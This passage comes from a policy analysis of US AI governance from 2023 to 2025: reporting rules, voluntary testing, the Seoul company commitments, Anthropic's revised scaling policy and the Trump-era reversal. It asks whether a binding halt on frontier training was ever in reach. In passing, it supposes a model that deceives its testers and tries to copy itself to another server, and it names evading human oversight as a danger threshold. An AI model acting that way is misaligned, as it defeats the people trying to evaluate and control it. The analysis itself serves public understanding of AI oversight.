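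The proposal also raised the networking speed that defines a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits a second. It dropped the condition that all the machines be in a single data center, so a company could not avoid reporting by splitting a cluster between two buildings. The bureau planned a separate survey for biological models. It estimated the total burden on all companies at 5,000 hours a year, about the working time of two or three employees, which is very little for companies that can afford such training runs.

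In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security called the reports "vital for ensuring these technologies meet stringent standards for safety and reliability". The legal notice instead emphasized the needs of the defense industry. It explained that the reports would help the government decide "whether action is necessary to stimulate development" of the models, and it did not mention stopping anything. Commerce had to justify the rule under the Defense Production Act, so the notice may understate the department's interest in safety, but it is still the official account of what the reports were for.

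The public had until October 11 to comment. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the proposal as neither enacted nor finalized. The order that the proposal was meant to carry out was revoked three months after the comment deadline.

### Testing by agreement

The order directed NIST to write guidance for red-teaming, but NIST sets standards and does not regulate companies. In November 2023 the administration announced an AI Safety Institute (AISI) within NIST to develop tests for advanced models. The institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, could not require a company to hand over a model.

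The U.S. AI Safety Institute had to ask developers for access to their models. On August 29, 2024, it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release. With its British counterpart, it tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The institutes published their findings after both models were already on sale.

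These agreements went further than section 4.2 by letting government staff examine a model themselves instead of reading the developer's account of its tests. But they were also weaker, because a company could decline to sign.

The national security memorandum that Biden issued on October 24, 2024, kept this arrangement. Section 4.8 of the order had called for the memorandum, mainly to govern military and intelligence uses of AI. The memorandum made AISI the government's main point of contact for testing frontier models and directed it to seek voluntary tests of at least two of them before release. If AISI or another agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, AISI was to share the findings and any recommendations for reducing the risk with the developer, who was free to ignore them.

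The administration was willing to prohibit some government uses of AI. A framework issued with the memorandum barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from decisions about launching nuclear weapons, but it placed no similar limit on what private companies could build.

### A license for exporting weights

In its final week, in January 2025, the Biden administration went beyond reports and voluntary tests with the AI diffusion rule. The rule changed the export controls on advanced chips and, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, added a control on model weights. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) specifies that this control covered certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private. The threshold was again 10²⁶ training operations.

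A company would have needed a government license to send such weights to many destinations, and the government could have refused. The rule restricted only where a frontier model could be sent. A developer could still have trained a model of any size in the United States, released it to American customers and kept improving it without a license. The rule also exempted models whose weights were already public, since an export license can't restrict access to something that anyone can download.

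On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, Commerce announced that it was rescinding it and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the bureau sent a final rule rescinding portions of the framework to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and had withdrawn it by March 13. Freifeld (2026) quotes Commerce calling the Biden rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", although people who had seen a draft of the replacement told Reuters that it seemed quite burdensome too. A former official attributed the withdrawal to disagreement within the administration. Ten months after the announcement, the government had stopped applying the weights control but had not formally repealed it.

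### Was it a first step toward a tripwire?

A tripwire halt needs a way to decide which models to examine, a way for the government to learn what those models can do, and an authority that can order a stop. The order created a compute threshold and a reporting channel, but it gave no one the power to stop a training run. If a company had reported in 2024 that its new model deceived testers and tried to copy itself to another server, it would have fulfilled its duty under section 4.2 and could have continued training immediately.

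Some of the order's critics thought the missing power would come later. Mehra argued that the reports seemed designed more to inform future regulation than to support defense production. Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat at the March 2024 hearing, quoted a witness whom Republicans had invited to an earlier session. The witness had called the order and related guidance "a big first step", but only one step in a longer process that Congress now had to join.

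Section 4.4 is the best evidence that the White House had not ruled out controls on AI training. It required the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to the president on how AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The report had to include recommendations for "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of dangerous models, including requirements for safety evaluations.

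But the request concerned only those weapons, so it did not cover a model that escaped human control, even though the order's definition included that danger. The order requested recommendations but did not commit the president to act on them. Homeland Security announced its report in April 2024, and the federal government issued no rule on training in the nine months before Biden left office.

The Commerce Department came closer to an if-then commitment in its work on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Section 4.6 of the order had asked for policy recommendations on these models. In July 2024, the department advised against restricting them yet because there was too little evidence of danger, but it wanted the government to keep monitoring the risks and be ready to act if they grew. It did not specify in advance what evidence would trigger a restriction, so developers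 could not have known what would make the government step in.

On balance, the order was a first step toward some form of regulation, which could have included a tripwire, meaning a test result that would require a developer to stop. The reports would have been just as useful for setting security standards, planning military purchases or deciding that no further rules were necessary. The administration had 15 months to specify a tripwire and never did. Its own memorandum covered what should happen after a dangerous finding but called only for recommendations. The administration might have accepted a halt for a model that demonstrably helped terrorists build a weapon, but it would probably have needed a new law from Congress to impose one.

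The order was far from a ban on superintelligence. No provision, including the 10²⁶ threshold, set a maximum size for a model. A company could train one a thousand times larger than the threshold as long as it filed its reports. The order's stated policy was that the United States should "lead in AI", and it directed agencies to recruit foreign researchers to help.

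## International statements and pledges the United States backed in 2023 and 2024

Two days after President Biden signed the executive order, Vice President Kamala Harris was in London for the first global summit on AI safety, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. Over the next year the administration endorsed a series of international texts on AI. Almost none were binding, but they show which ideas the administration would support in front of other governments, and a treaty to halt AI development would have had to start from such ideas.

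### Bletchley and the London speech

The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, backed the declaration that opened the summit. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns that frontier models have the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". One possible cause it lists is "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", the danger that most worries supporters of a superintelligence ban.

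The signatories made modest commitments to identify shared risks, study them together and write national policies, which could differ "based on national circumstances". They also encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and control harmful capabilities. The declaration sets out no steps for a government to take if one of its developers finds such a capability. It is a political statement, not a treaty, so it does not legally bind the countries that signed it.

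On the second day, a smaller group met without China to discuss safety testing. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the United States, nine other countries, the EU and several leading AI companies recognized the importance of governments and developers working together. The document is a chair's summary of the meeting, which is even weaker than a declaration. The practical result for the United States was the AI Safety Institute, which Harris had announced the day before. The institute later tested models by agreement with their developers.

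Harris made that announcement in a speech at the US Embassy. The White House's *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records her saying that AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons "could endanger the very existence of humanity". She then asked whether the threat was also existential for a senior who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, or a young father who goes to prison because of biased facial recognition. She argued that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

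Her wider definition is reasonable, since people were already suffering these harms, but it leads to different remedies. A halt triggered by a dangerous capability in a new model would not help a man misidentified by software the police bought years ago. An administration addressing so many dangers also had less reason to prioritize a halt.

Harris called company pledges "an initial step toward a safer AI future with more to come", and said that without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies choose profit over public safety. She wanted Congress to legislate "without stifling innovation".

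### A UN resolution with a stopping clause

The United States also proposed the UN General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI. The draft of March 11, 2024, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), named 55 sponsors, not including China. DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) reports that China and 122 other countries had joined as co-sponsors by the time the Assembly adopted it on March 21. The White House's *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024) called it a "historic step".

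The resolution won such wide agreement more easily because it is non-binding and deals mostly with sharing the benefits of AI with developing countries. However, its fifth paragraph calls on states to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that cannot be operated in compliance with human rights law or that pose "undue risks to the enjoyment of human rights".

The paragraph calls for conditional stopping, in a resolution that the United States itself proposed. Unlike a tripwire halt, it applies to the use of a system and not to its training, so a company could keep building a system as long as nobody used it. Each government would judge for itself which systems qualified, and the resolution excludes military AI. The paragraph does not support limits on frontier development, but the administration evidently had no objection in principle to telling people to stop using a dangerous system.

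### What was not up for negotiation in Geneva

In 2023, the Pentagon objected that adversaries would carry on during an AI pause. Only talks with China could remove that objection. Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their experts should meet, and the two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024.

American officials lowered expectations before the US-China talks in Geneva. Breaking Defense reported that one told reporters, "We're not looking to develop a joint statement." An official quoted in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* (Martina and Hunnicutt) also ruled out technical collaboration and said that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation". Those policies included the export controls that kept the most advanced AI chips out of China.

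After the U.S.-China talks on AI, each side published its own account. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) said the two sides had exchanged views on safety and risk management and the Americans had raised China's misuse of AI. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that Beijing complained of American "restrictions and pressure". Neither side announced an agreement.

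The administration gave up its most obvious source of leverage by excluding export controls from the talks. Any treaty to halt AI development would probably require chip inspections, and China would presumably want something in return for letting inspectors in. But one first meeting doesn't prove that Washington would never have eased export controls in exchange for inspections. A second official told Martina and Hunnicutt that the Americans hoped to learn whether some rules could be "embraced by all countries". The one rule they were already pressing China and Russia to accept was that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

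### Seoul: governments discuss thresholds

A week later Britain and South Korea held the second AI summit, in Seoul, and the United States joined its ministerial statement. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. They would try to define when a model's capabilities pose "severe risks" without precautions. Their examples were helping with chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight.

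This pledge was the closest the Biden administration came to an international threshold for halting dangerous models. Governments that want to halt such models together must first agree on what counts as dangerous, and those backing the pledge promised to work on that. They did not promise to act once a model crossed a threshold, and the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no shared thresholds.

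### Seoul: companies promise to stop

Sixteen companies went further than the governments by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the summit's first day. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others included Mistral of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu of China. Four more companies, two of them American, had joined by February 2025.

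The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* credits Britain and South Korea with securing the signatures, so the American endorsement was indirect. The United States took part in the summit and signed the ministers' statement, which uses the same idea of thresholds. The companies' promise to stop was new, but they also reaffirmed, as "current best practices", nearly everything they or their competitors had promised the White House in 2023.

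AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Under it, a company should proceed as follows:

1. Assess the risks of its frontier models before releasing them and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced, explain how it chose them, and give examples.
3. Plan the safeguards that will keep its models below the thresholds.
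4. If a model reaches a threshold, continue only if the company judges that the risk remaining after safeguards would be below it.
5. If no safeguards can achieve that, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

This has the form of a tripwire halt, because the company sets a condition in advance, checks for it and must stop if it is met. It also covers development, whereas the 2023 testing pledge applied only before public release.

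Suppose a company decides that it would be intolerable for a model to help someone with an undergraduate biology degree cultivate a dangerous virus. Halfway through training, its testers find that the model can do this. The company can add filters that block questions about viruses, protect the model's weights against theft, and continue training if it thinks these measures are good enough. It must stop only if testers keep getting past the filters and nobody can find a better safeguard.

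The company makes all these decisions. It sets the threshold, with input from its home government "as appropriate". It may consider outside evaluations, but it decides whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the filters work. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty described earlier, public testers would judge the model and governments would enforce their decision.

The commitments are voluntary and set no penalty for a company that breaks the promise. Companies also agree to be open about how they carry out the commitments, but they may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information. A regulator might still be able to act against a false public statement, as with the White House pledges. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt models that present extreme risks, but told the UK government that it would "obviously have to be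 accompanied by other regulatory measures".

The introduction also states that the companies' "approaches", as set out in all eight numbered paragraphs, "may evolve in the future", as long as the companies publicly explain the change. The promise to stop is in the fourth paragraph, so on a literal reading, a company could drop that promise, publish its reasons and still be in compliance.

### Who kept the promise

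Each company was supposed to publish a safety framework containing its thresholds before the Paris summit. By December 2025, ten months after the summit, twelve of the twenty had done so, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six had published nothing of the kind: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarized its existing practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on its devices.

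*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also reports that eight companies, including all three Chinese signatories, failed to publish a framework. Nine of the eleven American companies did publish one. This difference gives some support to officials who doubted that China's developers would observe a shared limit, but the support is weak because the pledge was voluntary and Chinese companies answer to their own government's rules. A French company and two American ones also failed to publish.

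Publishing a framework shows only that a company has described the point at which it would stop. It is harder to find out whether the company would actually do so, because no signatory is publicly known to have abandoned a model under the pledge's last step. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which adopted such a framework in September 2023, before the Seoul summit, and rewrote it in February 2026.

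### Anthropic drops its pause

The original Responsible Scaling Policy matched each level of dangerous capability with a set of safeguards. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In May 2025, the company activated one set of safeguards, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) judges that this part worked because the policy pushed the company to build better filters for dangerous questions and answers, at a reasonable cost to its business.

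Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from February 24, no longer includes a general commitment to pause. It separates the measures the company will take regardless of what others do from those it recommends to the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research.

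Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can already make such a case, it will wait until its own safeguards match theirs. These promises do not apply in a close race against careless rivals, the situation people worry about most. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it may still pause whenever it sees fit, but this does not commit it to pausing.

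Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old promise already had an escape clause. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second, from October 2024, widened this to cases where a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could mean very costly safeguards or even a pause.

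They think it is better to be honest about the limits of a promise than to keep one that nobody will follow. That seems right, but a pause by a leading company would have been a conspicuous warning to governments, and a company admitting to high risk in a published report will attract much less attention. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

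Holden Karnofsky, who had made the case for if-then commitments in 2024, led the rewriting, and the reasons given for it are relevant to any future treaty. The problem of competition from rivals supports a binding limit, because a rule that applied to every developer would remove that problem. Anthropic recommends that outside bodies judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

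Anthropic's other main reason was that its thresholds proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", which would trouble a government just as much. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish. A public testing institute would have the same difficulty, and a treaty would have to specify who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic resolved its doubts by adding safeguards as a precaution, which costs much less than stopping a training run.

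Anthropic also blamed slow government action and a shift in political priorities toward competitiveness and growth. Harris had called for legislation in her London speech. Congress had still not passed a law requiring Anthropic's competitors to pause when the company gave up its own pause in 2026.

### A treaty signed and not ratified

On September 5, 2024, the United States signed a binding treaty on AI drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human rights organization. The treaty, known as the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, is open to countries outside Europe. Signing signaled an intention to join, but the treaty's main obligations apply to a country only after it ratifies, and the Senate had not voted on the convention when Biden left office.

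The United States was willing to sign a convention that mentions a possible ban, but ratifying it would have changed little for frontier developers. Article 16 requires each member to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could make this assessment, decide that no ban was necessary and still comply. Each member may also choose whether to apply the convention's rules directly to private companies or address their risks in some other way, and members need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security.

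### Humans and nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi agreed to the administration's only AI limit with China when they met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The State Department had been pressing China to accept this principle, and China did so six months after the Geneva talks.

The United States and China both had an obvious interest in keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, since neither wants the other's computers to start a nuclear war. The statement also required little new from the United States. The Pentagon had committed in 2022 to keeping a human involved in such decisions, the October 2024 framework on government AI already required it, and no company had to change what it was building. The statement is a political commitment without inspections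 or penalties, and both countries can still use AI to detect attacks or advise commanders.

The Lima agreement is still a useful precedent because it shows that the two countries could agree on one thing AI must never do, even during their dispute over chips. But a promise about who makes a decision is much easier to give than a promise not to build something, so a treaty halting training runs would have been much harder to reach.

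### The record on autonomous weapons

Many governments have long wanted a binding treaty on weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. The United States has preferred non-binding rules, arguing that the existing laws of war already apply. In 2023 it launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and Harris announced in London that 30 other countries had joined. The declaration requires legal review of such systems but prohibits none of them.

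In December 2023 the United States was one of 152 states that voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which stressed the urgency of the issue and called for a report from the Secretary-General. A year later the United States was one of 166 states that voted for a resolution arranging further consultations. Neither resolution committed anyone to a treaty, so the Biden administration could support both without changing its position. In November 2025, under President Trump, the United States voted against that year's resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee, which adopted it by 156 votes to 5. Russia also voted against it.

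The new administration reversed the vote but not the underlying policy, since neither president wanted a binding treaty. This is a discouraging precedent for limits on AI in general, because autonomous weapons are a much narrower subject for regulation than superintelligence, and most of the world had asked for rules on them.

### How far Washington was willing to go

The Biden administration supported conditional stopping abroad as long as companies decided when to stop. It never asked for an outside body with the authority to declare a threshold crossed, which would have turned the Seoul promise into a binding limit. It might have done so for a narrow danger such as biological weapons, where ministers had already agreed to look for a common threshold, and it would probably have wanted to start with allies. With China, it accepted a single principle that matched existing US policy.

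The Biden administration did not propose a treaty to halt AI development or a ban on superintelligence to any foreign government. It took the possibility of losing control of AI seriously enough to sign the Bletchley Declaration, which warned about it. But the declaration, like Harris's speech and the UN resolution, is based on the assumption that AI development will continue and that governments should make it safe and share it widely. A ban would have required the administration to abandon that assumption, and none of its international texts suggests that it was considering this.

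## The January 2025 revocation and Vance's Paris speech

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, and gave no reason related to AI. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it 59th among the revoked measures, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one imposing sanctions over violence in the West Bank. The opening paragraphs attack diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism" but do not mention AI. Trump later put the number of revoked measures at 78 in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*.

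Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, without a vote in Congress. This ended its requirement that developers tell the government about large training runs and the results of their safety tests. He reported the revocation to the Speaker of the House on March 17, in a letter reproduced in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025).

Trump also started two reviews that day. His domestic and economic policy directors were to examine everything agencies had done under the 78 measures. His national security adviser had 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to cancel. This left the October 2024 memorandum on AI in force but at risk of cancellation.

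### Dominance as the official goal

Three days later Trump signed a second order, this one entirely about AI. *Executive Order 14179* (Federal Register, 2025) makes it US policy to keep and extend the country's "global AI dominance" for the sake of national security, economic competitiveness and human flourishing. It also calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

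Biden had also wanted the United States to lead in AI, but Trump made dominance the standard for judging every earlier measure. He told his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser to review all actions that agencies had taken under Biden's order and identify any that might be inconsistent with the new policy or an obstacle to it. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed.

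A safety measure could in principle pass this review. An official could argue that testing whether models can help someone make biological weapons serves the policy, because national security is one of its stated purposes. But the order does not tell reviewers to weigh the harm a measure prevents against the obstacle it creates, and an official who wanted to keep a safety measure would have had to make that case unprompted.

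The order also covers actions that agencies could not undo immediately. Until they finished, officials were to grant "all available exemptions" under the existing rules. Commerce never completed its regulation on quarterly reports, but even if it had, the new administration could have exempted companies wherever the rule permitted while repealing it. The reporting duty might therefore have lasted only a few months longer.

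Trump also asked the same three advisers for an action plan within 180 days, or by July 22, 2025. Neither January order proposed a limit on developers to replace the one he had removed.

### What ended and what survived

The two orders ended less of the Biden administration's work on AI than their language suggests, because much of that work rested on other legal authority or on none.

| Measure | Position after January 23, 2025 |
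|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 order, with its reporting duty | Ended on January 20 |
| Commerce's proposed rule on quarterly reports | Unfinished, and without the order behind it |
| Two budget-office memoranda on agencies' own use and purchase of AI | In force, with revisions due within 60 days |
| National security memorandum of October 2024 | In force, but under review |
| AI Safety Institute | Open, with an uncertain future |
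| Biden's order of January 14, 2025, on AI infrastructure | In force until July 23, 2025 |
| License for exporting the weights of the largest closed models | Still due to apply from May |
| The companies' voluntary commitments | Unchanged |

The infrastructure order lasted six months longer than the safety order. CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, which reproduces the notes to the US Code, dates the revocation to July 23. The order tied data center permits to security conditions, according to Brundage's *Emergency blog post*. Trump did not object to building data centers, which may explain why revoking this order was less urgent.

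The AI Safety Institute also outlasted the order. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, MacCarthy, a Georgetown University professor, was glad to see the safety summits change direction but still argued that testing institutions "under whatever name" were necessary to keep companies working on real risks. In February he did not know whether the institute would survive the review, which it did under a new name.

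The voluntary commitments, the weakest of the 2023 measures, were the least affected because they had never depended on the order. The government never withdrew them. They were meant to last until similar regulations came into force, and Trump made such regulations more distant by revoking the order, which was the closest thing to one. In early 2025, the commitments therefore had the best prospects of any of the 2023 measures.

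### What Vance said in Paris

Vice President JD Vance explained the new approach to other governments on February 11, 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. France and India hosted the summit, the third in a series that began at Bletchley Park. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), Vance began by saying that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about safety, the theme of the first summit.

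He then set out four priorities:

1. American AI would remain the "gold standard", and the United States would be other countries' preferred partner. The most powerful systems would be built in the United States with American-designed and American-made chips.
2. The administration would encourage growth and avoid "excessive regulation", which could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
3. AI had to remain free from ideological bias, and nobody should turn American AI into a tool for censorship.
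4. AI should help workers. Vance predicted that it would make them more productive and "never replace human beings", and he promised them a seat at the table in major policy decisions.

A halt or a ban would conflict most directly with the first priority, since a government cannot promise to host the most powerful AI systems and also agree that nobody may build them. The second priority is less clear. Vance objected to excessive regulation, which implies that some regulation would be acceptable, but he did not say how much. He also said that restricting AI's development "now" would unfairly help established companies and paralyze a very promising technology. The word "now" leaves room for later restrictions, although he gave no condition that would justify them.

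Vance spent much of the speech attacking European rules. He complained about the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle content, and the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. He said small firms faced endless compliance costs or the risk of huge fines, and that some blocked European users. He warned foreign governments that America "cannot and will not accept" tighter rules on its technology companies.

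Both of Vance's examples predate the current generation of AI models, and neither limits how powerful a model a company may train. He did not name the EU's AI Act, the binding European law that covers current models. His complaints were better evidence of hostility to European regulators than of a settled view on limiting frontier AI. He also said that countries needed "international regulatory regimes" that fostered AI rather than strangling it. A treaty to halt dangerous training would have to meet that condition, perhaps by letting all other development continue.

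### The argument about incumbents

Vance also questioned the motives of companies that ask for regulation. He said the people demanding the most aggressive rules very often already had an advantage in the market. He argued that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the company.

The suspicion is reasonable, since a large company can afford lawyers and safety staff that a start-up cannot, and Microsoft had publicly supported licensing for highly capable models in 2023. But the strength of the argument depends on the rule. Requiring every AI developer to have a license would favor the largest companies, but Biden's reporting duty applied only above a very high compute threshold, and the "startups and the grad students" Vance wanted to protect would have been far below it.

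If a halt stopped the next generation of models, today's leading companies could keep selling the current one without fear of a newcomer overtaking them, but they would lose the product on which they were spending most of their money. Since these companies were trying to build superintelligence, a ban on it would be a strange thing for them to seek for profit.

Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, shared some of Vance's concern about regulatory capture, in which rules serve the companies they are meant to control. But he replied that large companies were not the only ones warning of serious risks, and that many executives and employees did so even though they had little to gain from it under this administration. In the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the law professor Ignacio Cofone doubted the administration's commitment to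 fair markets, since the new head of the Federal Trade Commission was retreating from the previous head's vigorous antitrust policy. If market power was the problem, antitrust enforcement was the more obvious remedy.

### A dangerous weapon in the right hands

Vance closed with a story about holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but great tools for liberty in the right ones, and he compared AI to them. He warned that choosing "to hold ourselves back" would change the future of the project that Lafayette and America's founders had begun.

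In comparing AI to a sword, Vance accepted that it can be dangerous but attributed the danger to whoever holds it. He had said much the same earlier, when he promised to keep adversaries from obtaining AI capabilities that "threaten all of our people". On this view, the remedy is to protect chips and models from theft and to stay ahead. Vance did not discuss the case that most worries supporters of a ban, a model that its own developer cannot control. The comparison does not cover that case, because a sword never acts against the person holding it.

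Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", but that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". He added that "focus matters", and that the focus now had to be on opportunity. The caveat about safety concerns is the only sentence in the speech that leaves clear room for a safety limit. He did not say which concerns should stay, and he attached no measure to the caveat.

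### The statement that Washington and London refused to sign

The summit ended with a non-binding statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counts 61 countries and regional blocs among the signatories. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that China also signed.

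Neither the United States nor Britain explained at first why it had refused to sign, according to the Deccan Herald's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*. The British government then said that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. BusinessCloud quotes a second British explanation, that the text did not reflect Britain's positions on "opportunity and security". CSIS reports that the United States objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and to the language on inclusivity and diversity.

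Britain objected partly because the text did too little, while the United States objected to things in it that the administration disliked. Neither refusal was a rejection of a safety agreement. *AI regulation takes backseat* reports that the final statement did not mention significant AI risks or attempts to reduce them. The statement listed "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI among its priorities, but it contained nothing like the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul to develop.

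People who wanted strong limits disliked the statement too. Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* quotes Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, who said it ignored the consensus governments had reached at Bletchley on the risks of smarter-than-human AI. Brundage thought Vance's sentence about safety concerns went further than a leaked version of the statement, because Vance at least acknowledged there was something to be concerned about.

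Still, the refusal suggests that the administration would resist a binding treaty. It would not sign even a nonbinding text, reportedly in part because the text relied too much on multilateral action. A treaty that let foreign or international testers help decide when an American company must stop would rely on such action far more.

France did not defend the Bletchley approach either. After Vance had left, President Emmanuel Macron told the summit that he also favored cutting red tape, though DW reports that he thought regulation was needed for people to trust AI.

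### Supporters and critics

Supporters welcomed the speech mainly as a break with Europe. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised it as a rejection of regulation based on the precautionary principle, the idea that anyone introducing a risky technology should first show that it is safe. The institute favors "permissionless innovation", in which developers may proceed unless there is a good reason to stop them. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called the shift in emphasis away from safety "much-needed".

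If this reading is right, it is a much stronger argument against a ban than against a tripwire halt. The campaigners' proposed ban on superintelligence is the precautionary principle in its purest form, since nobody may build the technology until scientists agree that it can be done safely. A tripwire lets developers continue until a test result gives a reason to stop them. A believer in permissionless innovation could accept that if the test were reliable and the danger great enough.

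Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, also approved of the speech and quoted the sentence about safety concerns, but read the main message to Europe as a call to replace an overemphasis on safety with a focus on opportunity.

The harshest criticism came from people who expect AI to become dangerous soon. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called Vance's speech a "suicidal accelerationist speech", though he noted that Vance had changed his mind before when the facts changed and hoped he would again. *(Roughly) Daily* quotes the AI researcher Rob Miles, who found it depressing that the government had taken an approach that was right for almost every emerging technology but terrible for AI. Miles accepts most of Vance's general view of regulation but disagrees that AI is like other technologies, which Vance assumes when he compares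 it with the steam engine and steelmaking.

Two other commentators were less sure that the speech had ended the prospect of binding limits. Brundage inferred that Vance might accept light rules aimed only at the most extreme risks, since he had dismissed or played down all the others. Brundage acknowledged that this required some reading between the lines. An administration that wanted no new rules at all could have given the same speech. He was more confident about security, where both parties wanted to stop China and Russia from stealing American models. Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, thought that Vance "was right about a lot" but warned against concluding that safety concerns were obsolete. He wrote that the consensus on AI had changed every year since 2022 and expected it to be quite different again in 2026.

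### The question about a pause

Three months later, Vance faced a much more direct question in a podcast interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, released on May 21, 2025. Vance was in Rome for the inauguration of Pope Leo XIV at the time. A week earlier, in *An Interview With the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), Douthat had interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a forecast in which an arms race hastens the arrival of AI that humans may fail to control. Vance said he had read *AI 2027*.

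In *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025), Vance was much less cheerful about AI than he had been in Paris. He still expected it to help workers, and gave the example of bank tellers, whose numbers had grown despite the arrival of cash machines. But he worried that teenagers would form relationships with chatbots designed to keep their attention. He also thought that cybersecurity might soon cease to exist, leaving no bank account safe, and that AI could disrupt communications in space.

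Douthat then asked whether the US government was capable of "taking a pause" if AI seemed to be getting out of control somehow. He excluded the "ultimate Skynet scenario", a reference to the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. The situation he asked about is close to the one a tripwire halt is meant for.

Vance replied that he didn't know. He said that part of the arms race was the question of whether China would pause as well. If it did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. He also said he thought the Catholic Church was better equipped than the American government to provide moral leadership on AI.

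### A refusal, or a condition?

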